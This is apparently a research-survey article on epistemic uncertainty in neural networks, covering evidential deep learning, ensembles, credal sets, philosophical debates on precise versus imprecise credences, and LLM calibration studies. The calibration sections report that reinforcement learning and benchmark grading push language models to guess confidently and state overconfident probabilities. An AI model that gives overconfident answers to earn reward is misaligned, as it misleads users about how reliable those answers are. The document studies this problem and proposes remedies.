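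To get a reference for the predicted widths, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, trained 100 ordinary networks, each on a fresh training set from a known process, and measured how much their forecasts varied. They did this for training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. Without a penalty, the evidential networks' 95% bands were far too narrow. With λ = 0.01, they were wider but still substantially wrong, especially where there were no training data. Varying λ from 0 to 0.5 made little difference.

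A Bayesian could reject this reference because the variation between networks trained on different datasets doesn't include errors they all share. But a Bayesian posterior also narrows as data accumulate, so a fixed width could match either this reference or the posterior at only one dataset size.

Some methods use the loss of the average forecast instead of averaging the loss over the distribution. The parameters (1, 1) and (500, 500) then have the same loss because both give an average forecast of 50%, so which pair the network learns depends only on the penalty or on chance. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such networks 40 times on the same 1,000 examples without a penalty, the parameters varied widely between runs.

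### Evidential regression

Deep evidential regression, from 2020, applies the same idea to predicting a number. The network outputs a predicted mean and three positive values, ν, α and β. The estimated variance from noise is β/(α − 1), and the estimated variance from uncertainty about the mean is β/((α − 1)ν). Young says this estimator's formula builds in the expected decline with data, since ν plays the role of a count. But ν is an output of the network, and the fit to the data does not determine it.

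The likelihood of an observation depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 2, the settings below fit any dataset equally well.

| ν | β | Noise variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

The data determine the total of 2 but not how much of it counts as epistemic. The method's penalty multiplies the size of the prediction error by 2ν + α, so among equally good fits, the penalty is lowest for the smallest ν. At the optimum, nearly all the noise would count as epistemic, however many examples there were. Shen and colleagues report that an earlier study by Meinert and colleagues also found a degenerate optimum, which suggests that the method's good results come from stopping training before it reaches that optimum.

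### Why one label per input is not enough

Changing the loss function can't ensure that a network reports its epistemic uncertainty accurately when each input has only one label. Suppose one forecaster is sure that the chance of rain is 50%, and another thinks it is either 10% or 90%, with equal probability. Both give rain a 50% chance overall. A scoring rule depends only on the forecaster's report and whether it rained, so any report has the same expected score for both forecasters. Therefore, no rule can make each forecaster's true belief the uniquely best report.

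Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) developed this into a general theory in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimizes expected loss only by reporting their true belief. Bengs et al. conclude that there seems to be no such rule for second-order beliefs, and that learning about these beliefs requires a prior, which then influences the answer.

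Their theorems include the stronger claim that, under certain conditions, the true belief can't even tie for the best report. One of these conditions seems too broad, because it covers the squared error of the average forecast. Under that loss, the true belief ties for best with every other distribution that has the same average. The conclusion about strictly proper rules doesn't depend on this point.

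Researchers are still developing new penalties, for example in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025). These can make training more stable or produce more useful scores. But if the loss on each example depends only on the network's report and the label, the report that minimizes expected loss depends only on the label probabilities, not on how many examples the network has seen.

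### Do the scores still rank inputs usefully?

Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that many applications don't need the width to mean anything. Detecting unfamiliar images, for example, only requires that they score higher than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues tested this kind of detection with networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images included photographs from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, and images of house numbers. The table gives the AUROC with mutual information as the score.

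| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | 0.962 | 0.863 | 0.687 | 0.737 |
| Belief matching | 0.975 | 0.874 | 0.715 | 0.714 |
| Reversed prior network | 0.726 | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.616 |
| PostNet | 0.944 | 0.863 | 0.759 | 0.644 |
| NatPN | 0.178 | 0.263 | 0.564 | 0.435 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.958 | 0.890 | 0.781 | 0.766 |

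The defense holds for some methods on CIFAR-10 but much less well on CIFAR-100. When trained on CIFAR-100, the prior network did worst on TinyImageNet, even though its training had used TinyImageNet as the example of unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues found that prior networks are sensitive to architecture and improve without batch normalization, a common layer that rescales activations. On CIFAR-10, NatPN tended to rate familiar images as more uncertain than unfamiliar ones, but using the entropy of its Dirichlet distribution instead of mutual information raised its AUROC on house numbers from 0.178 to 0.670.

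The comparison doesn't include an ordinary classifier, so it doesn't show that evidential training improves the ranking. In the DUE and DDU papers, the predictive entropy of ordinary networks separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94, although those networks had a different architecture.

Shen and colleagues explain the successes without referring to epistemic uncertainty. Training pushes the sum of the parameters toward a large value on familiar images, and the sum is often lower on others. Using this sum for detection is almost the same as an existing method that uses the sum of the exponentiated class scores. Two of their experiments support this explanation. Replacing the KL objective with a squared error on the logarithms of the parameters gave similar detection. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 always improved detection, although it makes the reported certainty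 on familiar images more extreme.

This kind of ranking is less useful for deciding which familiar inputs need more labels. At the optimum, the network assigns the same parameters to a common kind of image and a rare one if their label probabilities are the same. Any difference in these parameters must come from incomplete training, which optimizing the objective tends to remove.

### Collecting several labels per input

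Pairs of independent labels for the same input can reveal missing knowledge, as in the rabbit-or-duck test by Osband and colleagues. The same idea works for training. Suppose a network can't distinguish two equally common kinds of drawing, and people call one kind a rabbit 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Two people will then both say "rabbit" in 41% of cases, not the 25% expected if every drawing were equally ambiguous. In general,

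P(both labels are 1) − P(one label is 1)² = variance of the true probability

The variance here is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, taken across the inputs that the network can't tell apart. Ordinary log loss on pairs is lowest on average when the network forecasts the correct 41%, so the network can learn this variance without a second-order loss. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson et al., 2024) proposed training on pairs, and its title refers to a test of whether a model improves its forecast by looking at another person's answer. In this example, seeing one "rabbit" answer should raise the forecast for the next answer from 50% to 82%. Someone who already knew the probability for that drawing would gain nothing from the other answer.

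If the network learns to distinguish the two kinds of drawing from more training data, the variance falls to zero, as epistemic uncertainty should. But the method needs enough pairs to learn from, and the labels in each pair must be independent. Annotators who copy each other would agree too often, which would look like missing knowledge. Web text rarely contains two independent continuations of the same long passage.

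Two labels per input are enough to find the variance of the true probabilities but not their whole distribution. For example, a true probability that is 0.1 or 0.9, each half the time, has a variance of 0.16. So does one that is 0, 0.5 or 1 with weights of 32%, 36% and 32%. The average entropy of the labels is 0.325 nats in the first case and 0.250 in the second, so the amount of noise differs. Even three labels per input can't separate these distributions, because both are symmetric about 0.5, but four can. Ahdritz and colleagues (2025) study the general requirement that, among inputs for which the network outputs the same second-order distribution, the true probabilities should follow that distribution. They call this higher-order calibration. Each additional label per input makes it possible to check one more moment of the distribution.

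### Distilling an ensemble

When each input has only one label, an ensemble can provide the training target for epistemic uncertainty. Researchers train several ordinary networks, then train another to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches their predictions. This avoids the impossibility result because the loss compares the Dirichlet with the ensemble's predicted distributions instead of with a label.

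Shen and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random 80% of the training set, and distilled them into one. The distilled network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily toward zero as the training set grew, while that of the evidential networks barely changed. The distilled network's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from others was 0.972 for house numbers and 0.896 for TinyImageNet. Detection improved as the number of networks rose from 5 to 100, so the method saves computation only after training.

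The amount of uncertainty can still be wrong. If each network only estimated an average, training on random 80% subsets would give their estimates a variance of 0.25σ²/N, when the correct variance is σ²/N. The standard deviation would shrink at the right rate as N grows, but it would be half the correct value. In real networks, differences between random seeds add further variation. The distilled network also reproduces any agreement that doesn't come from knowledge, such as the closer agreement Kirsch found between wider networks.

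### Predicting the excess error

Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP) treats the problem as ordinary regression. A second model learns to predict the main network's loss at each input, using observed losses on held-out examples as targets. Subtracting an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss gives an estimate of the reducible loss. If the network forecasts 90% when the true chance is 70%, for example, the reducible loss is 0.154 nats.

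The noise estimate is DEUP's weak point. If it came from the network's own predictive entropy, the excess in this example would appear to be 0.440 nats, because an overconfident network underestimates the noise. DEUP is therefore most reliable where the noise is known or close to zero, as in arithmetic. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty should fall with more training data, provided the second model is retrained as the network improves. The second model must also generalize, which is hardest on unfamiliar inputs. The linear probe that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained for a similar task mostly failed, though it had little training data.

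### Predicting a set of probabilities

Credal networks output a set of probabilities, such as an interval for each class, and a larger set means more epistemic uncertainty. A standard way to build an interval for a coin's probability of heads is to add two imaginary tosses to the observed ones, counting both as tails for the lower end and both as heads for the upper end. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, the interval runs from 5/12 to 7/12, or 0.417 to 0.583. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it runs from 0.499 to 0.501.

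This interval shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the error of the estimated probability shrinks only as 1/√N. After 1,000 tosses, the interval is 0.002 wide, but the estimate still has a standard error of 0.016. The interval measures how much the choice of prior matters, not how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. Someone also has to choose the number of imaginary tosses.

A network has no simple count of relevant examples from which to calculate its interval. One option is to use the lowest and highest forecasts in an ensemble as the ends. This interval narrows with more data only if the members' forecasts move closer together, and adding a member can widen it but never narrow it. Another option is to train a network on single labels to output the two ends directly. This has the same problem as the Dirichlet methods, because the interval with the lowest expected loss depends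 on the label probabilities and not on the number of examples.

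## Does a confident prediction mean a precise belief?

A confident prediction does not imply a precise belief. When a network gives one class a probability of 99%, that number doesn't show how easily new evidence would change it, or whether the evidence supports any single probability. Philosophers have debated both points since the 1920s, mostly using examples about coins and urns.

### One number or a range

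A precise (or sharp) credence represents a degree of belief as a single probability, while an imprecise credence uses a set or interval of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has a definite opinion about everything, but the belief belongs to the committee as a whole.

The usual argument for imprecise beliefs compares two coins. Someone has watched 1,000 tosses of one coin, half of them heads, and knows nothing about the other. By symmetry, a 50% chance of heads seems right for both, although the evidence for each forecast is very different. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2010 that evidence is rarely rich enough to justify a precise credence. On his view, the credence in heads is 0.5 for the watched coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the unknown coin.

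Sometimes not even a symmetry suggests 50%. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. If asked how likely it is that toothpaste comes next, most people would find "10% to 80%" a more natural answer than "54%". Elga nevertheless argues against imprecise credences.

In the 1920s, John Maynard Keynes described the difference between the coins as one of weight. On his account, new evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) notes that he later warned that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable".

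Defenders of precise credences can represent weight as resilience. A credence is resilient if new evidence moves it little. Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, introduced the idea that rational credences about chances should stay stable as one learns a wide range of other facts. Both coins get a credence of exactly 50%, but the credence for the unknown coin is much less resilient.

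### Three properties that come apart

Entropy measures how far a forecast is from certainty, resilience measures how little it changes with new evidence, and precision describes whether it is a single number or a range. The reference entry *credal resilience* compares two coins after four heads in a row. The table adds numerical examples, using Beta distributions (Dirichlet distributions with two classes) to represent beliefs about a coin's chance of heads.

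| Belief about the coin | Forecast of heads | Forecast after four heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tosses seen, half heads | 0.5 | 0.502 |
| No tosses seen, uniform prior | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| No tosses seen, every Beta prior allowed | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| No tosses seen, every Beta prior worth two tosses | 0 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 |

The top two rows have the same entropy and are both precise, but only the forecast for the watched coin is resilient. The third row is as imprecise as possible, yet its range doesn't move at all, because some of the allowed priors are so committed to tails that four heads hardly affect them, and others are just as committed to heads. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it doesn't affect a large class of imprecise credences. The fourth row avoids belief inertia because it limits how committed each prior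 can be.

Low entropy doesn't imply precision either. A doctor who knows only that a drug harms fewer than 3% of patients can confidently predict that the next patient will be unharmed, but this belief is imprecise because the probability could be anywhere from 97% to 100%.

The width of the range may not be a reliable measure of Keynes's weight, because added evidence can leave the range wide. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased. Their testimony adds evidence, but the range of reasonable forecasts may be wide. Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* defends a version of the width measure that Henry Kyburg proposed.

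### Two forecasts of 99%

Suppose an engineer gives parts from two factories the same 99% chance of passing inspection. Her belief about the new factory's pass rate is Beta(9.9, 0.1), which is worth about 10 inspections. Her belief about the old factory's is Beta(990, 10), worth about 1,000. If a belief Beta(a, b) meets s passes and f failures, the forecast becomes

(a + s)/(a + b + s + f)

| | New factory | Old factory |
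|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Entropy of the forecast (nats) | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Forecast after one pass | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Forecast after one failure | 0.900 | 0.989 |
| Failures in a row that lower it to 0.900 | 1 | 100 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.019 | 0.0005 |

The last row gives the mutual information between the next result and the unknown pass rate, which researchers also use to measure disagreement in an ensemble. It differs by a factor of nearly 40 between the two beliefs, even though their forecasts are identical. Both beliefs are precise, so mutual information here measures a lack of resilience rather than imprecision.

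A typical new observation would not reveal the difference between the two forecasts. The engineer expects 99 parts in 100 to pass, and a pass hardly changes either forecast. Testing how resilient a confident forecast is requires evidence that is unlikely under that forecast.

Resilience also differs from weight, because new evidence can make a forecast less resilient. Before any inspection, the next result should move the new factory's forecast by 0.0018 on average. After one failure, the expected movement rises to 0.015, because the failure has made the pass rate much less certain.

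### Why the output settles nothing

A classifier with a softmax output always produces exactly one distribution, so the precision of its output comes from its format. For example, given a description of the stranger's bag, a language model would assign the word "toothpaste" a single probability, to as many digits as the computer stores.

Mark Kaplan, whom the encyclopedia quotes, argued that someone who names 0.8 because they had to name some number may have no reason to prefer it to 0.79. Similarly, the softmax makes a network output specific probabilities for every input.

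Letting a network output ranges would not be enough to show how precise its beliefs are. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) builds on a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Evidential networks face the same obstacle. We can therefore infer little about a network's evidence from the absence of ranges in its output, and the intervals that credal networks output are not automatically meaningful either.

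A single forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output, also can't show how resilient a belief is, because the same network could output 0.99 for both factories. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to supply new evidence, either by retraining the network or, for a language model, by adding inspection results to the input.

The encyclopedia describes a compromise view on which a degree of belief is whatever plays the role of belief in decisions, assertions and reasoning. If we apply this view to a network, evidence about whether its beliefs are precise has to come from how it uses its probabilities, not from how many it outputs.

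### A mixture or a set of candidates

An ensemble produces several distributions, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is precise, because we can interpret those distributions in two ways. In the earlier example, the ensemble's two members forecast rain with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. We can treat them as a mixture of two equally weighted hypotheses, whose average is a precise forecast of 0.5. We can also treat them as a set of two candidates with no weights, which makes the forecast imprecise.

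The two readings can lead to different choices. Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if it rains. On the mixture reading, its expected gain is $10, so one should buy it. On the set reading, the expected gain is $50 according to one member and −$30 according to the other. Under a cautious rule, one picks the option whose worst expected gain is highest, which means declining the ticket, since declining has a gain of zero. Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, under which any option that is best according to at least one member is acceptable, so one may either buy or decline. If both members had forecast 0.5, one should buy the ticket under all of these rules.

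The encyclopedia points out that if someone assigns weights to a set of probabilities and decides by the weighted average, their belief is no longer imprecise. The decision then depends on the weights. If a third network also forecasts 0.1, the average falls to 0.37 and the ticket is no longer worth $40, although the set still runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Ordinary deep ensembles weight their members equally by convention, not because anyone has shown them to be equally probable. The set reading has the opposite weakness, because a single badly trained member can widen the range.

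The two readings also respond differently to evidence. Suppose each member's number is a fixed daily chance of rain, and it rains today. On the mixture reading, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the 0.9 member from 50% to 90%, and the forecast for tomorrow rises to 0.82. The standard rule for sets updates each member separately, which changes neither member's forecast, so the set stays the same. This is another case of belief inertia. Even after ten rainy days in a row, the 0.1 member would still belong to the set, although the probability of that record under it is one in ten billion. A possible remedy is to drop members under which the evidence was extremely improbable, but the encyclopedia says this idea still needs work.

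### Elga's case for precision

A second $40 ticket pays $100 if it stays dry. Together the tickets cost $80 and always pay $100, so buying both gains $20. These are Elga's bets with the stakes multiplied by four. He argues that a perfectly rational agent must accept at least one if she knows that both offers are coming, cares only about money and won't change her mind about the weather.

Anyone with a precise credence will buy at least one of the two tickets. A permissive rule such as Levi's allows someone whose credence is a range to reject both. Elga also considers evaluating bets at the midpoint of the range, but this gives every ticket an exact price. He argues that if the evidence is too vague for an exact probability, it should also be too vague for an exact price. He also opposes rules that require her to buy the second ticket if she rejected the first, because rejecting the first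 doesn't change what the second would pay.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the cautious rule escapes this argument. An agent who looks ahead sees that once she holds the rain ticket, buying the dry ticket guarantees $20. If she rejects the rain ticket, she will reject the dry ticket too and gain nothing. The rule therefore requires her to buy both. However, the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. It also helps only an agent who looks ahead, so a system that applied it to one ticket at a time would miss the $20.

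Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga's concession and this reply leave his conclusion much weaker than his title suggests. His argument is also about perfectly rational agents, and training a network to predict well doesn't guarantee that it behaves like one.

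### What would show that a system is a sharp believer?

A system is in effect a sharp believer if it treats its forecasts as known chances. It would then handle a 50% forecast for a coin it knows nothing about just as it would for a coin it has seen flipped many times. This standard is stricter than precision alone, because a precise credence can still change easily with new evidence. Three kinds of evidence would support the claim that a system meets it.

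If a system's belief were precise, its forecasts would change little when it received relevant evidence. Testing this requires surprising evidence, as in the example of the two factories. It also requires a case where the forecast should change, because a system that ignores its input would otherwise pass. Passing still wouldn't show that the belief is precise, because the range in the third row of the coin table never changes either.

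A system with a precise belief also wouldn't hedge or abstain where the plausible alternatives differ. Suppose it maximizes expected money and can buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. At any price, at least one side of the trade has an expected gain of zero or more, so the system never has a reason to refuse both. If the probability of rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the cautious rule buys below $10, sells above $90 and does neither in between. Risk aversion can also produce such a gap, so the test should include a bet on a known fair coin with the same stakes. If the system abstains equally often on the coin and the rain ticket, it is responding to risk or entropy, not to imprecision.

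Daniel Ellsberg's urn, the classic test of this kind, holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse, so no single set of probabilities explains both. One rival explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging it, and some experiments have found the pattern less common than researchers usually assume.

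The last kind of evidence is agreement among equally good models. If two networks with the same loss on new data predict 0.9 and 0.1 for the same input, each prediction partly reflects the network's random seed. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks can agree even where the data don't determine the answer. In Young's hidden-coin example, every network learned to predict 50% in region B, yet one label from that region should move the forecast to 82% or 18%. Those networks would pass a test of agreement even though a system that learned properly from the new label would fail the test of movement. The tests therefore need to be run together, as the next section does for language models.

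### Is a calibrated number enough?

Deciding whether to buy a single ticket requires only a well-calibrated precise credence, if the aim is to maximize expected money. Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if a coin lands heads. At a forecast of 50%, the expected gain is $10, whether the coin is known to be fair or has an equal chance of being biased to land heads 90% or 10% of the time. Averaged over many such coins, the forecasts are also equally well calibrated.

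The difference between the coins matters when several decisions depend on the same unknown. A thousand tickets on separate tosses of the fair coin will almost certainly gain between $5,000 and $15,000 in total, while a thousand on the other coin will either gain about $50,000 or lose about $30,000.

They also differ when you can wait before buying. Watching one toss of the fair coin is worth nothing, but one toss of the other coin moves the forecast to 82% or 18%. Buying only after heads raises the expected gain from $10 to $21, so seeing the toss is worth $11. Information is usually worth more when credences are less resilient (see the entry *credal resilience*).

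Someone with precise beliefs can handle both cases by assigning probabilities to combinations of outcomes, which determine how each forecast should change after each observation. The objection therefore refutes the claim that good decisions always need ranges of probabilities, but it doesn't show that one calibrated number per input is enough.

When the forecasts, prices and payoffs are equal, precise credences can't justify preferring a ticket on the fair coin to one on the unknown coin. According to the encyclopedia, resilience doesn't help because it doesn't affect expected gain. Only people who find the preference reasonable have this reason to use ranges instead.

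For networks, the case for ranges is strongest on inputs where nobody has checked the calibration. There may also be no good reason to weight ensemble members equally on such inputs, and the choice of weights alone can determine whether to buy, as with the third network in the rain example.

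## Do large language models behave as if their beliefs were precise?

Large language models sometimes behave as if their beliefs were precise, meaning that they treat their forecasts as known chances. This depends on the question and on how the model was trained. After pretraining alone, a model's probabilities usually match how often it is right. But a hint in the prompt tends to change its prediction more when it hasn't learned a fact than when the text could continue in several ways, even if its initial uncertainty was about the same in both cases. Reinforcement learning often makes models more confident without giving them more evidence.

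### Calibration before and after post-training

Pretraining on text produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example answers, people's preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well.

Researchers can measure the confidence of either kind of model from token probabilities, from how often each answer appears across many samples, or from a number the model writes. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

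More than 650 evaluations tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

Pretraining on log loss may explain calibration in base models. Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering that confidence to 60% would reduce its loss by about 0.023 nats per question, so training should lead to this adjustment if it is easy to learn. To learn it, the model must be able to predict its own mix of answers before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assumed that pretraining leads to all the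 adjustments that are easy to learn, and tested a consequence of this assumption on school mathematics problems. The models that could more easily learn to predict their own mix of answers were also better calibrated.

Reinforcement learning can change which probabilities a model is trained to give. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being correct and answer B has a 40% chance. Expected log loss is lowest if the model gives those probabilities. If the model instead gets 1 point for each correct answer, it averages 0.52 points by answering in those proportions and 0.60 by always answering A. Training therefore pushes the probability of A toward 100%, although the model has learned nothing new about which answer is correct. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that such rewards can lead models to put much of their probability on single outputs.

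The evidence fits this explanation. Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. They also found that, of three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the two trained with log loss (the base version and the version fine-tuned on example answers) were better calibrated than the one trained further on preferences. GPT-4 was an early example of the same pattern. In OpenAI's 2023 plots, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the model after reinforcement learning was not.

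Step-by-step reasoning disturbs calibration in another way. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The model's most common answer is right, but its confidence in that answer is only 60%. If this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100% and the model is badly underconfident. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems showed this pattern. The theory allows for it, because a model that needs to work out an answer can't predict its mix of answers in advance.

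### Confidence in words

A model can write down its confidence after it has finished reasoning. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished four-choice questions, requesting an answer and the probability that it was right. It used the Brier score, here the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses at random and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

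| Model or person | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score would have been 0.143. Its actual score was lower, which is better, so its stated confidence must have helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

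More reasoning improved GPT-5's score up to a point, but reasoning harmed calibration in the study by Nakkiran and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a model can give a good estimate at the end of its reasoning even if separate attempts often reach different answers.

A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models tended to report 25% confidence in their answers to these questions, although more than 25% of those answers were correct. This shows that the models could identify questions they lacked the information to answer, but not that their beliefs were imprecise, since 25% is also the right forecast for any given side of a fair four-sided die.

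Stated overconfidence also seems fairly easy to correct. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state its confidence cut its expected calibration error from 38.3% to 4.9%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Always stating the average accuracy would have scored 0.230, so the model's stated confidence also helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The paper concludes that the pretrained model already contained information about its uncertainty and that training made it better at putting that information into words.

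*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that large reasoning models also start out stating a narrow range of confidence values, which leaves reinforcement learning few alternatives to try. Fine-tuning the models to use a broader range before reinforcement learning improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. Overconfident wording is therefore weak evidence that a model has no internal record of its uncertainty.

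### Why models guess

Language models often give a specific answer when they could say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for this than precise belief. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", which rewards guessing. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers this way.

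Even a cautious agent with a wide range of probabilities would guess under these rules, because a guess can't score below zero. We therefore can't tell from a guess whether a belief is precise. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 90%, each mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 80% confident would then lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% confident would gain half a point.

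"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also explains why a well-calibrated model can still give false answers. A base model that hasn't learned someone's birthday should spread its probability over many dates, but each sampled answer names only one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. Although each answer looked confident, their disagreement suggests that the model's probability was spread widely.

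### Does a hint move the answer?

A model's entropy over the next word can be high because it doesn't know a fact, such as the missing birthday, or because the sentence has many possible endings. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, looked for a way to tell these cases apart. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so uncertainty about the next word reflects missing knowledge. "Vänern is" has many good continuations, so even a perfectly informed model would be uncertain.

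One study used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. Where a small model was uncertain and a large one was confident, it counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. Where both were uncertain, it counted the uncertainty as roughly aleatoric, although this group also includes facts neither model had learned.

Their test places a hint before the prompt, consisting of a copy of the prompt completed with one of the small model's own candidate words, then a marker that starts a new document. The word used in one document is strong evidence about the word in the next if the right word is a fixed fact, but weak evidence if writers can choose freely among many words.

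They first showed that a small transformer can learn this distinction. They trained it on questions marked as having either a fixed answer or a new random answer each time. It gave the two possible answers about equal probability both on random questions and on fixed questions it couldn't answer. A hint raised the probability of the suggested answer on those fixed questions, even when the hint was wrong, but not on the random ones.

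The effect was weaker on real text. Ahdritz and colleagues selected words for which LLaMA 7B's predictions had similar entropy, and scored each word by the lowest entropy that any hint produced. The table gives the AUROC of this score for predicting whether the larger model was confident, where 0.5 is chance.

| Small model | Larger model | Original entropy | Entropy after hints |
|---|---|---|---|
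| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | 0.59 | 0.53 |

This is evidence against precise beliefs in LLaMA. A model that treated every forecast as a known chance would never change its forecasts in response to the hint, but the hint moved some of LLaMA's forecasts more than others, even when their entropy was similar. The evidence is modest because the test failed on Pythia and nearly failed on LLaMA when no marker separated the hint from the prompt. The hint also came from the model itself, so some of the movement may be copying.

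Training a linear probe on the small model's activations was more accurate. With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the probe predicted whether the larger model was confident, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles and about 0.8 on code. These results cover only clear cases, and adding borderline words lowered the accuracy on Wikipedia from the high 80s to about 75%. A single network's activations can therefore contain information about gaps in its knowledge that is missing from its output probabilities.

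### Does the answer move by the right amount?

A forecast that responds to evidence can still respond too much or too little. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compares language models with exact Bayesian calculations. In one test, a model has to identify an invented protein class from a series of experiments. The class names and probabilities are new in every game, so memorized facts don't help. The experimenters specify the starting probabilities and how likely each class is to produce each result.

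Without step-by-step reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the probabilities exactly and remained consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. These results show that current models can update precise beliefs correctly when someone supplies the probabilities. The results are weaker evidence about beliefs acquired in training, because nobody knows the correct starting probabilities for those.

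Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' forecasts of future events were consistent with each other. If a model gives an event a probability of 60% and its opposite 50%, someone who bought a ticket that pays $1 on each outcome at those prices would spend $1.10 and always get back $1. This test assumes that the model would buy and sell at the same price. Someone whose belief is a range of probabilities wouldn't do that, so the test can detect incoherent forecasts but not imprecise beliefs.

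A weaker requirement, the martingale property, is that the forecast after the next observation must on average equal the current forecast. For the coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, one toss moves the forecast from 50% to 82% or 18%, which average 50%. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by giving models a series of random outcomes and having them generate more. The generated outcomes contain no new evidence, so on average they shouldn't change the forecast.

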